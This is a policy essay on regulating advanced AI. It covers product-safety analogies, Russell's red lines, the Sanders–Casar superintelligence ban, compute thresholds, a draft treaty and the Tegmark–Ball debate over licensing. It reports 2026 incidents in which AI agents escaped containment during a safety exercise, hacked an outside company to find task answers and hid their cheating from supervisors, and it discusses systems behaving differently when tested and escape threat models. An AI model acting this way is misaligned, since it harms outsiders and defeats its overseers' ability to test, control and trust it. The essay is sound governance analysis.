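| Testing that is itself safe | Simulators and ground tests come before test flights | Engineers test parts and simulate accidents | Small groups of volunteers try the drug first |

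AI systems built for one job can often meet the first condition. A hospital can specify that a program must detect a certain type of tumour in a certain type of scan. General-purpose models have no comparable job. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) accepted that "safe" is too general to define for such models and proposed starting with red lines. These are plainly unacceptable acts, such as a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. The developer would have to show in advance that its system would not do these things.

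Anthropic's models crossed the second of those lines in all four break-ins, so the idea has some practical use. Red lines work best for acts a computer can record, such as logging into a stranger's server. A line against advice on weapons is much harder to draw, because most of the relevant biology is also in textbooks. Red lines also leave out many ordinary harms, such as bias in hiring, which would need separate rules.

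Engineers do not understand the mechanisms of general-purpose models well enough to calculate failure rates from their parts. The FAA's method for complex electronics, in which engineers verify that a design meets written requirements, does not solve this problem. Developers of language models write requirements too, but nobody can identify which weights carry out a given requirement.

Medicines show that people can regulate something without fully understanding it, provided that trials predict what will happen later. Some computer programs, unlike pills, behave as if they can tell when they are being tested. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved on a computer. To stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, the researcher moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced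 faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. This made the test useless, even though the organisms had no intention of fooling anyone.

Many AI failures cause limited harm. A hiring tool that treats thousands of applicants unfairly is a serious problem, but officials can discover it, compensate people and change the tool. Regulators can learn from such mistakes as they learned from air crashes. They could not do so after a disaster that killed a large part of humanity or left people unable to correct the system responsible. Nuclear power is the closest comparison for AI risks of that size, although a dangerous model, unlike a meltdown, may not stay in one place.

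A company that hosts a model can withdraw it faster than an airline can bring its aircraft back. Open-weight models are more like the thalidomide tablets that doctors handed out without keeping records, but even harder to recover. A register of recipients might help when a developer releases weights only to known organisations, but it would do little once somebody had posted them on a public website.

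### Harm before release

Rick Korzekwa's objection to treating AI as an ordinary product rests on the remaining condition, safe testing. Under what he calls the product safety model, a developer builds a system, tests it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. This assumes that the public is mostly safe until release, which is reasonable for cars, since a faulty brake line endangers few people while the car is in the factory.

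Korzekwa argues that this assumption fails for advanced AI. A system that can plan may seek influence outside its test environment, because influence is useful for many goals. It might exploit a software flaw or persuade an employee to help. Once outside, it would not necessarily need much intelligence to cause widespread damage. In 1988 a simple self-copying program released from a computer at MIT infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day. A rule that applies only from release would not prevent such an escape. Korzekwa also objects that such a rule could not rely on test results, because a system can behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

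In 2023 this argument rested mostly on theory and small experiments. The 2026 incidents made it much stronger because the four break-ins by Anthropic's models and the UK institute's exercise all affected outsiders during tests. These were not escapes in Korzekwa's full sense, since the models already had internet access and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

People have been harmed during tests in older industries too. The Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. Thalidomide injured Americans in so-called trials while the FDA was still considering the application. Congress responded by regulating drug trials as well as drug sales.

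Korzekwa's argument is strongest against laws that apply only once a model is released, and weaker against product regulation in general. A government could require isolated computers, security checks and outside testers before a company finished training a model or began to use it internally. The SAFE AI Act covers internal use. Korzekwa allows that rules resembling product safety may well be part of a good approach, particularly early on.

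AI developers would still have more trouble than drug companies starting small. A drug company can begin with a low dose of the same drug it hopes to sell, but an AI developer that begins with a smaller model learns less from a safe start, because the larger model may have abilities the smaller one lacked. Testing one model in stages, with more tools and access each time, is closer to a drug trial. That helps only if the isolation holds and the model behaves in the early stages as it will in the later ones.

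### Russell's giant birds

Russell thinks that if AI cannot meet the standards of aviation, we should change the AI rather than look for standards that suit it better. In the 2024 talk, he explained why with a story about an imaginary aviation industry.

In this story, the Wright brothers' aeroplane loses to a rival technology, the breeding of ever larger birds. Eventually the birds reach wingspans of 150 to 200 feet and can carry passengers. The breeders ask the FAA to certify the birds. The FAA objects that "your birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean" and tells the breeders to come back when they can prove that accidents will be very rare. The breeders lobby Congress, which abolishes the rules, and the public suffers the consequences.

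Russell was answering AI companies that say they cannot comply with any rule requiring high confidence in a system's safety. Russell argues that the companies caused this problem themselves by choosing a technology that does not allow such confidence. They could instead build AI from parts that engineers understand, as designers of aircraft and power stations do. They could also build a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof, which would be very useful and could not lie about its results. On this view, failure to meet the five conditions is a reason to reject today's designs rather than to weaken the standard.

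The argument that AI developers should carry the burden of proof is persuasive. If a drug company said its pill was too complicated to test, the FDA would not approve it. The size of the AI industry and the money already spent on it are not reasons to treat AI developers differently.

The story is less fair in other ways. Russell's birds kill passengers in the tests, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI models and most come to no obvious harm. A bird that nearly always delivered its passengers safely, but might one day attack a city, would be a better comparison and a harder case for the FAA. In the story, aeroplanes are also already available as an alternative, but Russell admitted that the equivalent for AI is "still some distance away". Rejecting today's designs could therefore mean going without general-purpose AI for years. That may be the right choice for the most dangerous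 systems, but it is a major drawback that the story leaves out.

Aviation's history also counts against applying its present safety standard to AI unchanged. Neither the Wright brothers nor anyone else for decades afterward could have shown a catastrophic failure rate as low as 1 in a billion per hour. British officials derived the figure from the accident record of an established industry. Gradual improvement was tolerable in aviation, though, because an early crash killed only a few people.

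A reasonable compromise would be to follow the FAA's method and demand stronger evidence as the possible harm gets worse. A developer could get approval for a hiring tool with ordinary testing and a promise to correct faults. For a system that might cause mass deaths, the regulator would need evidence close to Russell's standard. Developers currently come nearest to that standard by pointing to their models' limited abilities, the same temporary evidence that METR relied on.

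## Bans on a capability: definitions, scope and enforcement

A regulator that followed the FAA's method would let a company build even a very dangerous kind of AI if the company had strong enough evidence that it was safe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September, would make building superintelligence a crime regardless of such evidence. A developer would therefore need to know before starting work which systems count as superintelligence.

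### What the bill would ban

The bill bans any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. According to the summary that Sanders and Casar published with their announcement, the first definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

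The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text as covering systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The definition no longer includes systems that only match human performance, or that exceed it in many domains but not most.

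The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The text lists six, and one is enough, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical commentary. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. Between them, Reason and Roll Call describe five of the six:

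- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The word "possess" extends the ban well beyond large developers. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits would apparently break the law by keeping it.

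### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would separately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold to presume systemic risk. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few government departments are fully staffed, so on a literal reading the pause could last for years. A president could also prolong it by leaving posts empty, or Congress could by refusing to fund them.

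After the pause, a licensing regime would require a company to have a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill therefore tries to remove unsafe systems as well as prohibit a technology, but the two parts are hard to combine. If the ban on precursor traits stayed in force, the department could approve a new model only if it had none of the six traits, and the leading models of 2026 probably have several.

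Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) explains as a court order to dissolve the business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The EU AI Act's largest fine, by contrast, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to *Reason*, the American bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a researcher who suspected that a model had a forbidden trait and kept training it might be guilty.

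The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties, coordination with allies and export controls.

### Do today's models already qualify?

Today's leading models very probably fall under the wording of 3 September. In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science about how quickly certain logic problems get harder as they grow. Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes how this unsettled scientists who had built careers on such questions. The same general-purpose models write software, translate and answer legal and medical questions. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*.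 These tasks span a broad range of domains by any ordinary meaning, and the models at least match most people in many of them.

Ganglani disagrees, arguing that no model on the market meets the bill's definition because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. These failures are real, but a system that beats people at most tasks can still be hopeless at some. Ganglani also wrote this two weeks before the announcement about the exponential time hypothesis.

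The introduced wording is harder to apply because it doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with. Today's models would beat the average adult at most written tasks, but they would beat specialists in their own fields much less often. They still cannot replace a whole research team. Anthropic reported in August that AI did 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, so people were closely involved in the rest.

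Counting tasks is no easier. A prosecutor could list a thousand kinds of written exercises and show that the model outperforms people on nearly all of them, while the defence could list a thousand judgements involved in running a small shop for a year and show the opposite. Both lists would be accurate, so a jury could not decide between them unless the bill named a set of tests or an official to choose one.

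An earlier bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines superintelligence in similar words but requires a system to meet every condition. The system must match or exceed people in most domains, work alone for long periods towards broad goals, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Energy Department, with daily fines for violations. But it would not make building superintelligence a crime, so a mistake in its definition would do less damage.

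| Definition | What a system must do | Leading models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September summary | Match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Very probably qualify |
| Sanders and Casar, bill as introduced | Exceed people in most domains or tasks | Depends on which people and which tasks |
| Hawley's bill | Meet all three conditions | Arguable, and much harder to prove |
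| Common definition among researchers | Exceed people in essentially all cognitive tasks | Do not qualify |

The second Sanders–Casar definition, on disempowering humanity, has the opposite problem, because no one has seen a system do this and no one can safely run a realistic test. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a model could carry out a plan it had never attempted. A system that was superhuman at designing viruses but mediocre at everything else might escape both definitions, since it would not beat people in most domains and might be unable to carry out a plan by itself.

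### The precursor list

The precursor traits partly fill these gaps. The virus designer would be illegal because it could help people make weapons, and prosecutors could act before a system reached superintelligence. But the list also covers much that already exists, including some fairly harmless software.

| Trait | Evidence in current AI | A more ordinary system it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | AI does about a quarter of Anthropic's research with little supervision | A program that searches for the best training settings |
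| Gets round restrictions to hack | OpenAI's agents broke into another company | A tool that a bank uses to attack its own network and find weaknesses |
| Helps design weapons | Researchers have used AI to create new viruses | A program that looks for medicines |
| Deceives humans | OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from their supervisors | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modifies its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite the software that runs them | A spam filter that retrains itself on new messages |

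In the OpenAI incident in July, more than a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents admitted to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. By any reasonable reading, the agents had at least two of the traits.

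Reason makes the strongest point against this part of the bill by quoting its sponsors, who said in September that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. Some supporters would welcome that, but it is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' description of the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI.

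Lawyers would also argue over the phrase "greatly accelerate". In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A jury might well call a tripling great and a 30% rise modest, and the evidence is consistent with both. Under Anthropic's own policy, a doubling that is plausibly due to AI counts as "dramatic" acceleration. The company told securities regulators that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that it already had. The word "automate" is broader still, since the bill would cover a system that automates the work without accelerating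 it.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses that term for fully automated AI research, which needs no human intervention. A ban with that definition would leave today's models legal, because people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. It would also be easy to evade, because a company could have an employee approve each step without reading it and claim that a human was involved. The SAFE AI bill addresses this problem better by requiring "meaningful" oversight, although a regulator would still have to define that.

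Supporters have a fair reply to complaints about vague wording. A Resistbot petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that laws routinely regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late. Competition law, for example, forbids companies to monopolise a market, and courts have spent more than a century interpreting that rule. But American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence makes clarity more important. The bill would be much stronger if developers could ask the department for a ruling on a planned system before building it.

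### Counting computation instead

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments, because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Sanders–Casar limit. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the pause would apply.

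Lawmakers care about a model's capabilities, but this figure measures the computation used to train it. The two rose together closely enough when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger, but they no longer do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Both Hawley's bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so neither would have covered those models. The Sanders–Casar limit of 10²⁵ might have, but Kaplan didn't say how many of the models were also below that limit.

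Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and less than 5 × 10²² in three years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would gradually stop covering the systems it was meant to cover. If the government kept lowering it, the rule would begin to cover universities and small companies, many of them doing nothing dangerous.

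Developers can also add capability after the operations have been counted. They can let a model work on a problem for longer, connect it to better tools, or run many copies together. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, relying on much of the computation someone else has already used to train the large model. A statute can require some of this to be included in the count, but each addition makes the total harder to calculate and easier to dispute.

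Outsiders would also have trouble checking the figure. Kaplan noted that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high, so a department that relied on them would have accused the wrong developers. The department would need access to company records or the chips.

A regulator can still use the amount of computation to decide which training runs to examine, and then test the resulting models. But a computation threshold that defined a crime would soon be out of date unless somebody had the authority to revise it every few months.

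### Catching a violation

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department would monitor leading AI systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle. The July incident suggests that it would still depend heavily on the companies. If OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing, an outside inspector would probably have taken longer.

Heavy penalties would give developers even more reason not to look for dangerous traits, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about. A developer that found a forbidden trait during training would already possess an illegal system, and the employee who ran the test would have created evidence for prosecutors. Ignoring an obvious risk could itself count as reckless, so companies would still have a reason to test, but only as much as they had to. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting developers who stopped training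 and reported the result within a day or two.

The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to promises they had made. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Meta that it would "stop development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. The promises show that the companies once considered stopping a reasonable response to some results. But the companies promised to stop when safeguards were inadequate, which is closer to removing unsafe systems than to a permanent ban.

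### A draft international agreement

A domestic ban does not apply to laboratories in other countries. To address this, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits apply to the chips, training runs and research that developers would need to create superintelligence, so they do not depend on anyone recognising it.

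The draft sorts training runs by size. Members would forbid any run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, since a developer could otherwise keep improving an old model indefinitely. People could keep using current applications that are safe.

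To enforce these limits, members would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to be in a registered facility where inspectors could check how it was being used. The threshold is low so that large training runs would take a long time on a hidden cluster below it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in real training, so 16 of them would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. A hidden cluster just below the limit would therefore need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

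If algorithms became six times more efficient, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about eight months instead of four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training or on ways to spread a training run across many small sites.

Research is harder to inspect than chips, because it can be done by two people with a whiteboard. The draft relies on several methods, including intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. GovAI estimates that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, which makes this more practical than it sounds. But GovAI also expects that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, and inspectors would then have to monitor existing models as well as scientists.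 The government would also be telling scientists what they may study and publish, and in the United States such a law would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

The draft would allow members to respond to countries that refuse to stop by seizing chips, sabotaging projects by computer and even attacking facilities. This threat might deter a small state, but using it against a nuclear power could start the sort of catastrophe that the agreement is meant to prevent. The agreement therefore depends heavily on China and the United States both joining.

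Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that AI progress could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist. A year later, both warnings look right. A limit of 10²⁴ now permits more capable models than it did when they chose it, so governments adopting the draft in 2027 would have to start with lower limits.

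### The cost to innovation

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has opposed the ban, arguing that it would harm innovation. The drug-discovery program that also designed poisons illustrates the concern, because banning its harmful ability would also remove the useful one unless developers could separate them.

Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken with some enthusiasm about medical breakthroughs. This defends the pause, because a program that reads scans can normally be trained with far less than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't defend the precursor list, which has no lower limit on computation. A small model that designed proteins could be illegal if it also helped people design a toxin. The sponsors could fix much of this by applying the list only to general-purpose systems above a certain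 level of capability and leaving specialised tools to other laws.

Some people who build these systems accept the loss, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He supported the bill because, he said, superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti).

### Rival countries

Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Many in the technology industry make a milder version of this argument and, according to Casar, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. China is interested in superintelligence too. IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) describes a paper in which Chinese researchers set out five stages towards AI that improves itself. The paper also lists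 obstacles, including a shortage of computing power and unsolved safety problems.

Supporters of the ban answer that winning is worthless if the winner cannot control what it built. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, and the bill would have the new department work with the State Department on a worldwide ban. Export controls would slow down anyone who refused to join, and the obstacles described in the Chinese paper suggest that chips are a real constraint.

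Which side is right depends mostly on how likely a loss of control is. If nobody can control superintelligence, an American company that builds it first endangers Americans as much as a Chinese one would. If somebody can, a country that stopped alone could face a rival with an enormous military advantage. The bill takes a considerable risk because its pause would begin immediately, whether or not China had agreed to anything. A version that took full effect only after other leading countries had signed would be safer against rivals, but it would leave American companies free to continue until then. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed starting with a smaller agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

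### Concentration of power

A department that can charter companies, dissolve them and supervise their research would be very powerful. Existing developers might benefit, because they could afford the lawyers and paperwork a charter required. The international draft would concentrate power further, since a few governments would oversee most of the world's AI chips. Officials might be tempted to keep the most powerful systems for their own armed forces or police.

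The sponsors see the concentration of power as a reason to act. Sanders argues that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" now make decisions that belong to the public. This is a strong argument against the status quo, because voters can remove a government but have no vote on OpenAI's management. It is a weaker argument for this particular department, which would answer to a single president.

A ban's effect would depend heavily on whether it applied to the government. American courts generally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. A ban that stopped companies from building superintelligence but left the Pentagon free to try would exempt the institution best able to use it by force. Congress would need to bind federal agencies explicitly and give inspectors from outside the executive branch access to secret programmes,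 which no administration is likely to welcome.

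## When a strict safety standard has the same effect as a ban

Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, but many other supporters of a ban would lift it once somebody showed that the technology was safe. This conditional ban closely resembles a strict safety standard, which bars developers from using a system until they show that it is safe. The ban applies to building the system rather than using it, but lifting it requires much the same evidence. If no developer can produce that evidence, both rules keep the same systems out of use.

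### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a conditional prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". Its signers include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Superintelligence*, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed. The Future of Life Institute has since counted about 134,000 signatures.

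Stuart Russell, who also signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He saw it as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes most of the first condition, but scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which depends on the builders as well as the method. One laboratory could prove that a safe design exists while a careless rival prepared to build an unsafe one.

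The second condition, public consent, matters because the signers had different worries. Max Tegmark, who spoke to many of them, told Dean Ball in their debate that Mullen mainly feared loss of control, which a proof of safety would address. Steve Bannon feared that American workers would come to depend on handouts, and some religious leaders saw a threat to human dignity (Shapira). Even a perfectly controllable superintelligence could cause both harms.

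The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with the Statement. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 34% would wait for confirmation and 30% said never. Fortune (2025) described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for proof, although nearly half of them had said the technology should never be developed.

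Tegmark says the poll shows that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), are less lopsided. In them, 16% of adults favoured development under current conditions, as fast as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16% were classed as ambiguous. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe and everyone kept to their answers, the 34% would join the first 16%, and half the public would favour development. The Statement does not define "strong", so its signers could disagree about whether half was enough.

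In the poll, about 73% of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. At least 37% must have supported both, so the poll does not show whether Americans would prefer a standard or a prohibition.

### Can a law avoid defining superintelligence?

Ball's first objection is that any law would have to define superintelligence, and the definition would probably cover useful systems. He described a future model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up science and AI research, and beats every human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a model by about 2030 and thought it might not be dangerous at all. In practice, he said, officials would allow the next generation of models and ban the one after it for seeming too scary. Sanders and Casar have had trouble drafting their own definitions,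 which suggests that this worry is reasonable.

Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. Congress could instead list the harms that society will not accept. A developer would have to persuade independent experts who have no financial stake that its system's harms were small enough to be acceptable. If the developer could not show convincingly that a very powerful system would not overthrow the US government, the regulator would reject the application and tell the company to come back when it could. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with that requirement alone.

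This makes the drafting easier but does not remove the problem. Tegmark's rule would apply to any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", and someone would have to choose the experts. Even a program that schedules trains can cause harm. But a mistake in the scope would be much less serious than under the Sanders–Casar bill, because a developer covered by accident would have to write a safety case, whereas under the bill it could go to prison.

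Tegmark also defended the Statement's vagueness as deliberate. He argued that Americans agreed the law should forbid child pornography before experts settled the exact age limit and the definition of pornography. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, signed the Statement but thought Ball had a point. Labenz dislikes the idea of an FDA-like regulator for AI, and he took supporters' repeated use of the FDA as a model as a sign that it would be hard to turn the Statement into good policy.

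### Ball's objections to licensing

Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime instead of a ban, and Tegmark more or less agreed. Ball still opposed licensing. AI will disrupt many businesses and occupations even if it works well, and Ball expects the people it threatens to use a general AI regulator as a "cudgel" against change.

Ball illustrated this with two imaginary panels. In the first, the nine Supreme Court justices vote in public on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. Ball would not support such a law but would not worry much about its results, because he expects the justices to approve a beneficial model unanimously. In the second, union representatives and other interested groups consider whether a model might eliminate jobs or harm the economy, and they might block the same model. Tegmark accepted that this could happen.

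The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March 2026, supports Ball's concern. The bill quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, which is a safety condition. But Congress would also have to pass laws that prevented AI from displacing workers, shared AI companies' wealth with the public, and ensured that new data centres created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Some of these other conditions may be good policy, but they have little to do with whether a model is safe, so a company that proved its model safe still couldn't build a data centre until they were met.

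Congress could reduce this problem by naming a few harms in the statute and forbidding the regulator to consider anything else. Ball doubts that a regulator's mandate would stay that narrow in a democracy.

Ball also argued that licensing locks old assumptions into law. The trials the FDA requires measure average effects over large groups of patients, which suits many drugs but not a treatment designed for one person's cancer. Similarly, an AI regulator that accepted only the results of millions of test runs might reject a system whose safety rested on a mathematical proof.

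### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters when the evidence does not settle whether a system is safe enough, which is common at the frontier.

Under Ball's preferred rule, a company could release a new technology as long as it was not reckless or grossly negligent, and courts would make it pay for any harm. Ball conceded that this fails for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay damages for a pandemic that costs $100 trillion, and nobody could sue after human extinction. But he thinks people who propose a licensing regime also have a heavy burden of proof, because such regimes are costly and hard to change. In an interview with Wiblin, Ball said government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He expects AI standards to develop over a decade or more of experience, perhaps after superintelligence arrives, whereas Tegmark would require proof of safety first.

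Ball suspects that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra somewhat supports this, but such restraint offers little protection against a model whose danger the tests fail to reveal.

Tegmark and Ball estimate the danger very differently. Tegmark's research group studied a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and calculated that it would fail 92% of the time even in its most optimistic scenario. Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though Labenz reports that Ball later said he had made up the number on the spot. The two figures measure different things, and neither is reliable enough to write into law.

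The effect of a safety standard depends heavily on the regulator's beliefs about the risk. Suppose Congress allowed at most a one-in-1,000 chance that a superintelligent system would escape control. A regulator who trusted Tegmark's calculation would refuse every application that relied on the control method it assessed, so the statute would act as a ban on those systems. A regulator who shared Ball's view might approve nearly all of them under the same statute.

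### Making AI safe and making safe AI

Russell would accept a standard that excluded all of today's leading models. In his 2024 talk, he distinguished between making AI safe and making safe AI. People who try to make AI safe take whatever the industry builds and look for ways to control it. Russell compared this to being asked to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe after it lands on Earth. People who make safe AI start with a design whose safety they can prove, so that ideally they would not need to test it.

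One of Russell's candidates is the assistance game, a mathematical description of a machine that must serve people's interests without knowing exactly what those interests are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to leave things alone unless it is confident that people want them changed. It also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to is evidence that it is about to do something they would dislike. Russell thinks researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that people would be happy with the result. By 2024, researchers had such a system helping players in the video game Minecraft, but it was far from being able to replace ChatGPT.

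Russell's red lines, such as breaking into other computers, would push the industry towards designs of this kind, because developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross them. Ideally, the lines would be clear enough for a computer to detect violations. As a backup, systems might need an off switch and a detector that nobody could remove. Russell also proposes computer hardware that would run only software with a proof of safety, which the hardware could check. This would help against people who did not intend to obey the law.

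Testing alone can never show that a system will not cross a red line, because even a very long run of clean trials could still come from a system with a failure rate above zero. If regulators required proof that a system would *never* break into another computer, they would therefore forbid every system whose only evidence of safety came from tests, including all the leading models. If they instead accepted a very low rate of break-ins, a developer could meet this demanding but ordinary standard with enough clean and realistic trials.

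Russell says that companies that could not comply chose the wrong technology, as in his story about the giant birds. His standard would let a company build a superintelligent system if it found a provably safe design, but doing so would still be a crime under the Sanders–Casar bill.

### Does safety research require building the system?

Ball's strongest argument against a conditional prohibition is that it may prevent anyone from meeting its conditions. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, he said, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a controlled setting. If the law forbids this, they may never be able to prove it safe, and the ban could become permanent by accident. If the law exempts an approved group, that group gets a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball thought could also be dangerous.

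Tegmark compared AI research to work on dangerous viruses, which scientists may do only in special laboratories and with prior approval. Congress could likewise license several competing laboratories, which would reduce the danger of a monopoly. But the laboratories would have to contain what they built, and the break-ins of 2026 show that AI companies have sometimes failed to contain even much weaker systems.

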